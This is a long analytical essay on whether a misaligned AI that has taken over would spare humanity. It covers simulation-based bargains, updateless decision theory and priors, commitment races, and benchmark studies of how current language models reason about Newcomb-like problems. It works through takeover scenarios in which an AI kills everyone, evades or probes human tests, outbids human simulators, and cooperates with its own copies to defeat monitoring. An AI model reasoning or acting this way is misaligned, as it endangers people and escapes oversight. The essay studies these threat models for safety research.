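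Suppose they split their entire universe evenly among the AIs that pass the test. Each AI gets a trillionth of a universe, so the thousand simulated AIs for every real one get a billionth between them. If the delay is a year and Matolcsi's highest estimate is right, the real AI loses a hundred-millionth of a universe by sparing humans, which is ten times what the thousand receive together. So an AI that is almost certain it is in a simulation would still do better, on average, by killing everyone.

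The general case works out the same way. Let *m* be the share of worlds in which humans win, *n* the number of simulations they run in each, *r* the share of their universe that they pay out in total, and *c* the share of its own universe that a real AI gives up by sparing humans. Each simulated AI receives *r* / *n*. If the AI regards every simulated takeover as one more place where it might be, as Matolcsi does, binding itself is worthwhile when

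*n* × *m* × (*r* / *n*) > (1 − *m*) × *c*

and *n* cancels. What remains is the payment condition for the original bargain, with winners who always know what the AI did. So simulations give a CDT agent a reason to count the reward, but they do not make the reward any bigger. Running more of them helps only if the winners also spend more, as they would if they paid ten planets each time.

The number of simulations does matter to an AI that wants only its own survival, because it affects the chance that somebody can switch the AI off. Soares objected that an offer to such an AI is a threat. The winners would create copies of the AI whose fate depended on obedience, and they would do so only because they expected it to give in. The copies would have been better off on the whole if nobody had made the offer. In his view, a sane agent ignores such threats.

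Matolcsi denied that he was threatening anyone, because he wanted every AI to be better off for having existed, including those that failed. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the AI cares about the total or the average welfare of its copies. One more contented copy on a server raises the total, but a trillion copies on servers bring the average far below the welfare of a single copy ruling a universe.

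### Simulators with other aims

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, wrote that the AI could run simulations too. After it has won, it could simulate many young AIs in just enough detail to fool them. A young AI would then think it was probably in one of those simulations and could safely pursue its goals. If humans have a small chance *p* of winning and would run *S* simulations if they won, the victorious AI needs to run only about *S* × *p* / *p*′ of its own to reduce a young AI's chance of being in a human simulation to *p*′. With *p* at 1% and a million human simulations, 100,000 simulations by each victorious AI would reduce that chance to about one in eleven.

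This lowers the young AI's confidence that humans are watching, but it doesn't by itself change what the AI should do. If a simulation rewards neither choice, the AI loses nothing by sparing the humans, because the planet it leaves them isn't real. For every hundred civilizations in the example, there are still a million human simulations that each give the AI ten planets for sparing humans, and only 99 real takeovers in which sparing them loses it one planet. To cancel the humans' offer, the victorious AI would have to reward young AIs for killing humans.

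Matolcsi gave a similar reply, saying that the victorious AI would lose the most by rewarding the simulated AIs and outbidding the humans. A paperclip maximizer could give planets to copies of itself at no loss, because the planets would become paperclips either way, but for the same reason the copies would gain nothing. AIs with other goals would want planets that the victorious AI would rather keep.

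An AI that cares only about its own survival could use Bushnaq's strategy more easily, since letting a copy survive takes few resources and the copy values survival highly. Matolcsi had considered an AI that would take over the universe, run many simulations of its own youth, and grant every copy eternal life. He didn't know how to reason about that strategy, but thought it might stop the AI from handing power back to humans. He thought sparing the people on Earth would still be worthwhile, because it would take few resources and improve the AI's chances in simulations run by humans.

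Bushnaq himself doubted that such an arms race would happen. He thought a good decision theory would have a paperclip maximizer choose the action associated with the most paperclips, and that the number of simulations would not affect its choice.

Some simulators might not be interested in sparing humans. The essay *Our Reality* argues that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, which is watching what sort of superintelligence humans build to learn what rivals it may meet as it expands. Such a simulator would have no obvious reason to reward mercy, but by the same arithmetic, it would make little difference to the AI's choice as long as it did not reward killing either. Matolcsi worried more that the AI would think of so many possible simulators that human winners no longer stood out, and would then do as it pleased or try to satisfy whichever simulators seemed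 most likely.

### Waiting to find out

An AI that doubts whether its world is real might prefer to find out before doing anything it can't undo. One commenter suggested that it could leave humans alive until its own powerful simulations showed whether the trade was genuine, and then kill them if it was not. It could then use the sunlight that it would otherwise have left to the Earth for the rest of its existence.

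Matolcsi's rules are meant to discourage this by failing any AI that starts to investigate before binding itself. If its world is a simulation, the AI forfeits the ten planets, and if its world is real, it has used time and resources to learn that it could have killed everyone at the start. Investigating is therefore never better for the AI than killing everyone immediately, and binding itself is better than both whenever the chance of a simulation is above 1 in 11.

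The rules work only if the winners can recognise an investigation. Matolcsi mentions successors clever enough to see through the deception, large-scale colonization of space that the winners would have to simulate, and computations that would take them a great deal of computing power. Physicists who test whether our world is a simulation face a similar risk. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that such experiments might lead the simulators to end the simulation, and shows how to include that risk when estimating an experiment's value.

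Soares, discussing a related insurance scheme among civilizations, remarked that anyone whose offer lapses if you think about it too hard invites suspicion, but he thought such an offer can still be reasonable if the payment exceeds the value of what you agree not to find out. Knowing for certain would save Matolcsi's AI at most the planet it gives up if its world is real. A payment of ten planets would cover that unless the AI was already fairly sure that its world was real. Soares's suspicion applies more strongly when the AI has to forgo years of expansion, because the value of finding out grows with the delay.

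### Making the change early and making it last

The AI that waited would also have to keep humans alive in the meantime. Another commenter replied that most of the resources needed to spare humans would be used in that period, before the AI becomes really clever. Greenblatt noted that the AI may also predict too poorly during that period for ordinary acausal trade to work.

Simulations solve part of this problem. The winners can watch the AI's behaviour instead of forecasting it, and the AI can suspect that the winners exist without having a detailed model of them. But it still has to guess what they want. Matolcsi thinks this extends a skill the AI learned in training, when it became good at predicting which actions would earn a human's approval. The task is harder because the AI has never dealt with the simulators, but he doesn't consider it extremely hard. The AI would also have to judge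 whether humans who had won would run the tests and reward it, which depends on the humans.

The delay is harder to avoid. The quickest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would leave it uninhabitable. Matolcsi suggests that the AI could build its industry on Mars instead. He also expects a careful AI to spend some time thinking before it sends probes across the universe, because it could lose control of them. If it would have waited anyway, it may lose little by leaving humans alive in the meantime.

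The commitment itself may be the most difficult part. A misaligned AI exists because its makers failed to give it the goals they intended and make them last. To pass the test, it has to succeed at much the same task on its own code, and ensure that every successor it ever builds, including ones far smarter than itself, will leave humans alone. Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that this essentially requires solving alignment. The AI is allowed to take as long as it needs. He thinks this would be a small burden, because the AI should solve alignment before building smarter successors anyway if it wants them to share its goals.

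That reply is convincing for an AI that would have stopped to solve alignment anyway, but weaker for one that would have relied on copies of itself and expanded at once. On Greenblatt's figures, with even odds, the AI would accept a delay of up to about a hundred years, so a search longer than that would make the bargain a bad one. The AI also has to find the solution without becoming much smarter, since the rules forbid that until it has bound itself.

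If the AI adds a prohibition on harming humans but keeps its old goal, a later and cleverer version will have a reason to look for ways around the prohibition, and will know that no one is watching. Changing the goal so that the AI wants humans left alone removes that reason. Matolcsi mentions modifying both goals and constraints. The winners in his proposal would inspect the work and withhold the planets if it was careless, so an AI that can't tell whether anyone will inspect its code has reason to be equally careful in the real world. Even with that motive, it may not know how to make the change well.

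An AI that follows UDT would not need to make this change to spare humans, because it would keep to the policy that looked best under its prior even after it was sure it had won. It would still have to make sure its successors reasoned the same way.

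## How current AI models reason about such choices

Whether a victorious AI would spare anyone depends largely on which decision theory it follows. Researchers can only question current AIs about this, mostly language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have mainly given these models problems like Newcomb's, in which a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. They have done very little work on the victorious AI's problem, which is whether to keep its side of a bargain once it knows it has nothing left to gain.

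### What models know and what they prefer

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test capability and have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a particular scenario. Others test attitudes by asking what the model itself would do where CDT and EDT disagree. A model could understand CDT perfectly and still reject it. Models with higher capability scores tended to prefer EDT's answers, and models that did well on general tests of ability were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

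General capability still predicted a model's choice in a scenario after the team controlled for the model's score on the capability questions about that scenario. They checked this because all the models might have leaned the same way, with the weaker ones just worse at working out which answer EDT favours.

The dataset has since become a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 130 attitude questions and 407 capability questions, on which random guessing scores 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. These questions can therefore hardly measure further improvement.

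Anthropic ran the dataset on its own recent models and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The models that understood decision theory better again agreed more with EDT. The same model also agreed with EDT more when it spent more computation on its answer, which is some evidence that thinking longer moves models away from CDT.

The benchmark's team found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejecting causal decision theory among Anthropic's models, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's and about 0.8 across all developers. For Anthropic's leading models, release date predicted attitudes just as well as capability did, so the cause could be anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next, such as the training text.

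A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 model answers to systematically varied problems and found 84% agreement with evidential decision theory (EDT) on average. The models answered 93.8% of the capability questions about EDT correctly but only 48.7% of those about causal decision theory (CDT), so some may have favoured EDT because they did not understand CDT. That can't explain the preference in models that answered nearly all the capability questions correctly.

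### Paying after the outcome is known

A high EDT score does not show what a model would do in the victorious AI's place. EDT, FDT and UDT give the same answer to most of DTBench's attitude questions, so a model that follows any of them would score well. They give different answers in counterfactual mugging, which is the case that matters if human-win worlds are not real.

DTBench includes a few cases of this sort, among them Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, reviewed the answers of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model. Excluding questions that also measured something other than decision theory, she found 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of these, EDT, FDT and an updateless version of EDT all recommend the same thing, so the model departed from all three. Ordinary EDT and the updateless theories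 differ on only two of the 17. The model may have been reasoning updatelessly on those two, but they are far too few to establish a habit.

Some of the questions Cooper left out show how hard attitudes are to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but it could equally reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

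The models can discuss the updateless theories. At its highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions, and Anthropic counted 102 answers in which it explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. When asked, models usually say they prefer FDT or UDT to EDT. But stating a preference for a theory is easier than following it when that means losing money, and some people who endorse UDT in conversation would probably struggle to hand over the $100.

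No published experiment appears to have repeatedly tested current models on counterfactual mugging and reported how often they pay. An experimenter could do this simply by asking for the $100 after tails in two versions of the game. In the first, as in Nesov's postscript, the coin lands tails in almost every branch. In the second, a quantum coin has produced a real branch where Omega pays out. A CDT model would refuse in both versions, an updateless model would pay in both, and an EDT model would pay only in the quantum version, and only if it valued money in the other branch. By May 2026, DTBench's developers were tentatively planning to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

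### Acting on a resemblance

Models' behavior may also differ from their answers to questions about theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

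Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by 60% to 80%. If you treat the score as the chance that the other player will switch when you do, cooperating is the better choice above 50% in this game, so the models were somewhat more cautious than that reasoning requires. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player's decision as something it could not influence, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and went back to defecting at higher scores.

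Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the players' reasons into 17 types. The reasons were mostly about the player's own payoff and seldom about the welfare of both players. As similarity rose, the argument that two like-minded players should expect to make the same choice became more common, appearing in as many as 96% of the answers. This is mildly encouraging for the bargain, because a paperclip maximizer could reason the same way without caring about anyone.

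The models often did not check whether the score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted such scores, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

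The bargain with human winners depends on *a*, the extra chance of a reward that the AI gets by sparing humans. If an irrelevant number can persuade an AI that *a* is high, the AI is not weighing the winners' forecast, and somebody with other aims could persuade it just as easily. A superintelligence would presumably notice that coin tosses give no information about another player, so the part of the experiment most favourable to humans may also be the least likely to carry over.

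### How firm the verdicts are

The forum post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* described an informal test in early 2026 of seven leading models, all of which took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then lowered the prize in the closed box from $1 million to $1,001, a dollar more than the open box holds. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010. Even an EDT agent should therefore take both boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

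DeepSeek and Kimi did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes. Grok got the same figures but stayed with one box. Claude also stayed with one box, but wrote that part of its original conviction had come from the size of the prize, and called the inclination to take both boxes a mistake. That inclination may have been sound, given a predictor who is almost always right but not perfect. Grok and Claude seem to have defended one-boxing as a principle rather than applying EDT or FDT to the numbers.

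The tester ran only a few prompts and acknowledged that the wording might have affected the answers. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked plainly and one box when told to set aside what most philosophers think. All seven models first gave the "thirder" answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, but a series of forum posts could sometimes persuade Claude to take a rival position. If a few paragraphs can change a model's answer, a superintelligence with years to think could well reach a different answer from today's models.

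### Rewards from far away

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some researchers expect this to produce reward-seekers, AIs whose goal is the score itself. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research that such AIs will probably follow causal decision theory (CDT), because many of these training methods favour actions that cause a high score.

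Suppose a developer turned Nesov's game into a training exercise, with points for dollars and a predictor that consults a copy of the model. When the coin lands tails, paying scores −100 and refusing scores 0, so training makes refusal more likely. When it lands heads, the model gets 10,000 points if the predictor expects it to pay on tails, but it takes no action, so training doesn't credit paying for those points. A model that started out paying would learn to refuse and lose the points on heads, and its average score would fall from 4,950 to 0. A developer who instead trained one model to pay and another to refuse, and kept whichever had the higher average, would keep the one that pays. The result therefore depends on whether training credits single actions or whole policies, and reinforcement learning usually credits actions.

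How a reward-seeker responds to an offer from another world also depends on what it counts as reward. If it wants only the number that the scoring program in front of it records, it can set that number itself after a takeover, and ten planets elsewhere are worthless to it. If it wants reward from anyone, at any time, it might respond to a developer who promises to later raise the scores of models that behaved well, or to human winners who promise to build a copy of it and give the copy a perfect score.

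Training can't easily distinguish a goal that includes distant rewards from one that doesn't, because the immediate score is nearly always the only reward available. It would correct a model that gave up points on its tasks in the hope of a distant reward. But a model that did its tasks as well as it could, and considered distant offers only when no points were at stake, would look the same as one that ignored them. After a takeover, nobody would be left to take points away, and a goal that includes distant rewards could start to matter.

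A reward-seeker that follows causal decision theory might respond to a promise to re-score old models, or to Matolcsi's simulated test, but not to an offer from winners in a branch that no signal can reach. An AI that responds to distant rewards is also dangerous before a takeover, because anyone who can make it a credible promise could compete with its developers for influence over it.

### From a chatbot to a victorious AI

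The trend away from CDT across several developers' models is evidence against the assumption that all capable AIs will be causal decision theorists, but it is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would choose. The models may be repeating views from their training text. In the 2020 survey of philosophers cited in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, about 39% took both boxes, more than chose any other answer, so models that take one box are not simply repeating the most common academic view. But people who write about decision theory online, particularly on LessWrong, tend to favour one box, and the training text contains a lot of their work. A disposition absorbed from text could still be real, though nobody has tested whether it persists when the model's choice has real stakes for it.

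Current models are also a skewed sample, because developers release models whose training went roughly as planned, while the victorious AI is one whose training failed in some important way. Its goals would differ from those of today's models, and its decision theory might too. If it can rewrite itself, it could also change its decision theory later.

Developers could try to influence which decision theory their models adopt, but they have reasons to hesitate. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT may be better at cooperating with copies of themselves without communicating, which would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. The same inclination that might lead a victorious AI to spare humans might also help it win. Three of the researchers who created the 2024 dataset worry more that companies will train models towards CDT without noticing. In early 2026, their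 project at Redwood Research had raised $80,050 of the $800,000 it was seeking.

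## Which prior an updateless AI would reason from

An updateless AI follows whichever policy is best by its prior, so nobody can say what it would do after its victory without knowing which prior it uses. Theories that update don't have this problem. Standard decision theory, as Meacham describes it, bases its advice only on the agent's current credences, its values and the acts open to it. An updateless agent ranks its policies by some other set of beliefs. A victorious AI could use its beliefs from the middle of training, its different beliefs from just before the takeover, or probabilities it works out that nobody ever held.

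The choice of prior can determine whether the AI spares humans. Greenblatt's figures are a reward of one part in a million for a loss of one part in 100 million, so sparing humans is worthwhile for the AI only if its prior gives more than about 1% weight to worlds where humans win. The table applies these figures to three weights, again assuming that the reward depends entirely on the AI's policy and that the AI loses one part in 100 million for each year of delay.

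| Weight of human-win worlds | Average gain from sparing humans (billionths of a universe) | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +495 | 100 years |
| 0.02 | +10 | Two years |
| 0.001 | −9 | Five weeks |

At a weight of 0.02, an AI that gave the winners only a 40% chance of keeping their word would kill everyone. At a weight of 0.001, the winners could still make the bargain work by offering ten times as much, or one part in 100,000 of their universe.

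### What each prior leaves out

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not about others. For example, the AI might disregard its victory when it ranks policies but still take into account how careless its makers were. The candidate priors differ in which facts they include.

| Where the prior comes from | What the AI treats as settled |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs just before the takeover | Everything except whether the takeover works |
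| Its beliefs at the end of training | Its own goals and abilities, and the state of the world at that date |
| Its beliefs when it became updateless | Whatever it happened to know then |
| All possible worlds, weighted by simplicity | Logic and mathematics |
| All possible worlds, with logic also in doubt | As little as it can manage |

### The eve of the takeover

Just before it acts, the AI has some estimate of its chance of failing. A prior taken at this point includes worlds where humans win, because people who stopped the AI might go on to align a later one. The weight on those worlds is the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that people then succeed at alignment.

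A patient AI would wait until it was nearly certain to win. If it put its chance of failure at one in a thousand, worlds where humans win would have a weight of at most 0.001, and it would kill everyone. An AI that expected its makers to retrain it next week might attempt a takeover with a 30% chance of failure. If it thought people would then align a later AI half the time, those worlds would have a weight of 0.15, and it would spare humans. So on this prior, the patient AI is more likely to win but doesn't keep the bargain.

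### The end of training

At the end of its training, the AI has its goals but hasn't yet acted on them. Its makers could still examine it and throw it away, or another developer could align a more powerful AI first. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that its makers catch it and a 20% chance that they then align its replacement. Worlds where humans win then get a weight of 0.02, and the AI narrowly decides to spare humans. A slightly lower estimate of either chance would reverse that decision.

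The end of training is also a vague date, because developers often keep training a model after deploying it. And a language model may give different odds for the same event when the question is worded differently. An AI that wanted to recover the beliefs it had at the end of training might find several sets of them.

### The date on which it became updateless

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin use "time 0" for the moment whose beliefs an agent relies on when it decides to go updateless. If training made the AI updateless, time 0 falls somewhere in its training, and its prior could give a large weight to worlds where humans win.

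An AI that makes itself updateless has a reason to keep the probabilities it holds at that moment, but no obvious reason to return to earlier ones. If it did this after taking over, its prior would already include its victory. It would give almost no weight to worlds where humans won, so it would still kill humans or refuse the bargain. Becoming updateless therefore helps humans only if the AI does it before taking over.

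Adopting updatelessness very early creates another problem, because the AI's goals may have changed since. A half-trained model that became updateless would have chosen the policy that served its goals at the time. If it came to want paperclips only later, it would have to combine its present goals with its old beliefs, a combination it never had at any one time.

### Worlds weighted by simplicity

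The AI could also ignore its own history and start from every world that might exist, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The standard version halves a world's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. This prior certainly includes worlds where humans win, but their weight is very hard to estimate.

A one-bit difference in description length can decide whether the AI spares humans. Suppose there were only two worlds to compare, one that humans win and one that an AI wins. On Greenblatt's figures, the AI spares humans if the odds of the human-win world are better than 1 to 100. If that world takes six more bits to describe than the AI-win world, the odds are 1 to 64 and the AI spares humans. If it takes seven more, the odds are 1 to 128 and it kills them. Switching to a different description language can change the lengths by far more than the eight bits computers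 commonly use to store a single letter, and the method doesn't determine which language is right.

In practice, many worlds would share the same simple laws and differ only in how chance events turned out, so the weight would depend mostly on how often those laws lead to victory by humans or other evolved species. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources. He thought preventing the worst slaughter would take fairly few resources even if the share were one in a thousand. With the figures used here, that is true only if the winners give up about one part in 100,000 of their resources. Turchin put the chance that someone creates an aligned AI at about 10%, give or take a factor of ten. At the bottom of his range the weight is 1%, which is almost exactly the threshold.

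### Leaving logic out as well

Whether humans win may depend partly on logical or mathematical facts. In another comment, Soares contrasted two views that a person might be unable to choose between. One is that the facts of computer science let a civilization bumble its way to aligned AI, and the other is that ours is nowhere near up to the task. If the second view is true, it was true in every branch, and a prior that takes the facts of computer science for granted may give human-win worlds almost no weight. An AI that set those facts aside and treated the two views as equally likely could give human-win worlds a weight of up to 0.5.

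So humans would do best with an AI that ignored these facts too, although whether an agent should honour odds on something it could have calculated is a separate dispute. The AI can't ignore all of logic, because it needs some to work out what its policies would lead to, so it has to decide which mathematical facts to reason from. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set logical priors, and they aren't sure that reasonable principles for doing so exist.

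### An AI that exists because alignment failed

A misaligned AI may be able to infer a lot from its own existence, because makers who had succeeded at alignment would have built something with other goals. Once it has its goals and understands where they came from, it knows that at least one attempt at alignment failed, and it may never have assigned much probability to human success since becoming the agent it is now.

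How much this matters depends on whether AIs like it also turn up in worlds where humans win. Suppose that an outside observer, before anyone built the AI, would have given humans an even chance. The AI then takes its own existence into account:

- If AIs with its goals are as common in human-win worlds as in AI-win worlds, its existence tells it nothing, and human-win worlds keep a weight of 0.5.
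- If they are one forty-ninth as common there, the weight falls to 0.02.
- If they are a thousandth as common, it falls to about 0.001.

On these figures, the bargain still works if such AIs are more than a hundredth as common in human-win worlds as in AI-win worlds. They might be if people usually learn to align AI by building misaligned ones and catching them, since many human-win worlds would then have had such an AI in a laboratory. Hardly any would have had one if people win only by getting the first dangerous AI right. The human winners in Matolcsi's proposal would also create such AIs on purpose in their simulations, which would make these AIs common in human-win worlds if simulated AIs count.

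The AI's earliest beliefs may also be more favourable to the bargain than its later ones. Partway through training, a model could have absorbed human forecasts of an even chance that alignment would succeed, without yet knowing that it was itself misaligned. But the half-trained model would have held those beliefs, and its goals may have been different from the final model's.

### Reaching back past its own creation

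The AI would probably have to adopt a prior from before it existed in order to give full weight to worlds where humans win. One justification is that Wei Dai's original proposal builds a prior into the algorithm, and this prior does not have to match what the agent believed at any time in its life. An AI built this way would treat even its own existence as an input. But somebody has to choose the prior, and the makers of a misaligned AI have already failed to give it the goals they intended, so they may also fail to give it the prior they intended.

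Another justification is the argument from average earnings, applied to all the worlds that were possible before anyone built the AI. The argument is weaker here than in Nesov's game, because no agent with the AI's goals ever stood to gain from agreeing to pay.

Matolcsi saw no reason to use the odds from the present rather than those from 200 years ago. He thought it was enough that civilizations similar to ours exist whose members would think of the same proposal. The gain from an earlier date could be large. Even Soares, who had accepted that fifty years was probably long enough for chance to change the outcome, wondered how many lucky events it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

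Soares pointed out that people in branches that split off recently would care most about saving us, but nearly all of them are dead if we are. People in branches that split off long ago are more likely to have survived, but ours is one of far more lost populations they would have to save. The payment condition accounts for this if the weight of AI-win worlds includes every lost world since the chosen date. If humans win in one world in a hundred, there are 99 lost worlds for each winning one. Sparing the humans in all 99 would use 99 parts in 100 million of a universe, which is just within Greenblatt's budget of one part in a million.

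Once the AI is willing to reason from a point before its own creation, it has no obvious place to stop. Two hundred years ago is no more special than the origin of life or the beginning of the universe, and the odds could be different at each. If it keeps going back, it ends up at the prior over all possible worlds, which raises difficulties about description lengths.

### Possibilities the AI had not thought of

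A prior can also leave out a possibility because the agent never imagined it. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice scores 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver can predict her perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, he foresees it and swerves, so that policy looks best to her.

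Some drivers, however, are crazy and never swerve. If Alice gives probability *q* to the other driver being crazy, never swerving scores −10*q* on average, while swerving for a driver who keeps going scores −1. She should therefore swerve if *q* is above one in ten. But suppose she has never thought of crazy drivers. She goes updateless, resolves never to swerve, and then sees the other car coming straight at her. It occurs to her only now that the other driver might be crazy.

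A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the new idea and drives on. An "open-minded" one asks what odds she should have given to crazy drivers at time 0, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best by those odds. If she thinks she should have treated both kinds of driver as equally likely, driving on scores −5 and swerving scores −1, so she swerves. The oncoming car has only made her think of a possibility that her prior should have included. She does not treat the car as evidence that this driver is crazy, which would be ordinary updating.

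The victorious AI could be in Alice's position if it became updateless early, with a prior that included human victories but no winners who would reward it for sparing people. A closed-minded AI would then kill everyone, even if it later read about the bargain and found it convincing. An open-minded AI would ask how probable it should have considered such winners at time 0, and might spare people. It would also have to ask this about any simulators or rival AIs it later thought of that might reward it for killing people.

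Open-mindedness helps less with evidence from the AI's own existence. Suppose an AI knew at time 0 that its makers had failed, and for that reason gave worlds where humans win a weight of 0.001. It did not overlook any possibility, so thinking of a new one gives it no reason to raise that weight. It might raise it if it discovered a better principle for choosing priors. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should be able to revisit their commitments for that reason, but they have not worked out how.

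There is also no agreed way to choose the new odds. A popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when a new one is added. If the AI thought its own victory was 49 times as likely as a human one, it would still think so. But the proposal does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so it would leave open how likely human winners are to pay. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility can affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

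### The price of an open mind

Open-minded agents are easier to manipulate. In Alice's game, an ordinary driver who predicts that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can keep going on purpose to make her think of them, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy its improved prior recommends. They prefer the improved prior, because an agent that refuses to be exploited will also crash into drivers who really are crazy.

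In his post, Matolcsi openly tries to give an AI the idea of this bargain. If the winners would keep their side of it, he has done the AI a favour. If none of them would, he has exploited it, since it spares the people on Earth and gives up a small part of its universe because it read about a promise that nobody would keep. An AI that suspected this would want to know how likely the promise had been, not just that somebody had thought of it.

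The winners also have to predict what the AI would do. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment, so an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. In the bargain, winners who could not foresee every idea an open-minded AI might have would be less sure that it would have spared humans. Their doubt would lower *a*, the extra chance of a reward that the AI gets by sparing humans. At a weight of 0.02, that drop could be enough to end the bargain.

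### What the AI gives up by not learning

LessWrong's article on the subject, also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems that had a high probability in the prior, but in some senses "does not learn".

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega keeps coming back about a single coin toss. With Nesov's stakes, an agent whose prior never changes would pay $100 every time, because each payment has an expected gain of $4,950 under its prior. After fifty visits it would have paid $5,000 over a coin it knew all along had landed tails. An updateless AI could face something similar if winners kept offering rewards for more and more concessions, all depending on the outcome it already knows.

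Defenders of updatelessness reply that such an agent never has to avoid information, because its policy already covers how to respond to whatever it learns. That is a good answer for an agent that has worked out its entire policy, but a real AI would work out parts of its policy as it went along, and by then its view of which policy was best might depend on what it had learned. It can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, since that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

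Suppose the AI started from a prior that gave humans an even chance of winning, and discovered after its victory that their main alignment method could never have worked. If it updates on that fact, the probability it gives to human-win worlds might drop to 0.001, and it would kill everyone. If it ignores the fact, it spares people because of an estimate it knows was mistaken. The neighbours who insured each other's houses could have the same problem. One of them might find out in December that her walls had been fireproof since the house was built, so her house was never going to burn and she had agreed in January to share a risk she did not have. Some people would say she should pay anyway, because nobody knew this in January. Others would say the price was based on an error.

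UDT with a fixed prior keeps the bargain whether the agent learns the outcome or learns that its prior had the odds wrong. An agent that wanted to correct its errors and still keep its bargains would need a rule for distinguishing evidence about the outcome from evidence about the odds. These are hard for the AI to separate, because its victory is also evidence that humans never had much of a chance.

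### The race to commit

Updateless agents also have a reason to fix their priors early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that judge each act only by its expected consequences, regardless of what happened before. Such agents threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and they give in to credible threats. In Chicken, the first of them to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve rather than crash.

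The order in which the agents learn about each other matters more than when they act. An agent that works out what its opponent will do before deciding what to do has in effect moved second, even if the opponent acts a year later. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, and an agent may want to commit before it thinks too much. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once", and he expects agents to feel pressure to do it as soon as possible, when they know least.

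An early start to updateless reasoning would help humans by keeping knowledge of the AI's victory out of its prior. It could also hurt them, because an AI in a hurry might not have thought of the bargain, or might have committed itself to terms that nobody would meet.

The winners could make the same mistake. At even odds, the AI breaks even if they pay one part in 100 million of their universe. Matolcsi thinks that people now alive would together offer one part in 10 million. Suppose the AI hopes for more and commits to killing everyone unless the winners would pay one part in a million, while the humans have committed never to pay more than one part in 10 million, each side expecting the other to give way. Any payment between the AI's break-even point and the humans' limit would have suited both, but their commitments now prevent them from accepting one, and the people on Earth die.

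Kokotajlo's example is a pair of AIs that each resolve to punish anybody who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a formula for dividing the gains from a deal, and the other has a different formula in mind. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. He thinks they might not foresee this, because the pressure to commit early could make them act before they were wise enough to do so. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it irrevocably.

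He isn't certain the problem is big, but he would not be surprised if solving it mattered more than giving AIs the right values. One suggested remedy is a waiting period, during which commitments do not yet bind and each party can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. Agents who meet could agree on one, but the victorious AI and the winners can't communicate. Each would have to predict that the other would wait, and an agent that was sure of this could commit first.

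## Bargains over facts the AI can calculate

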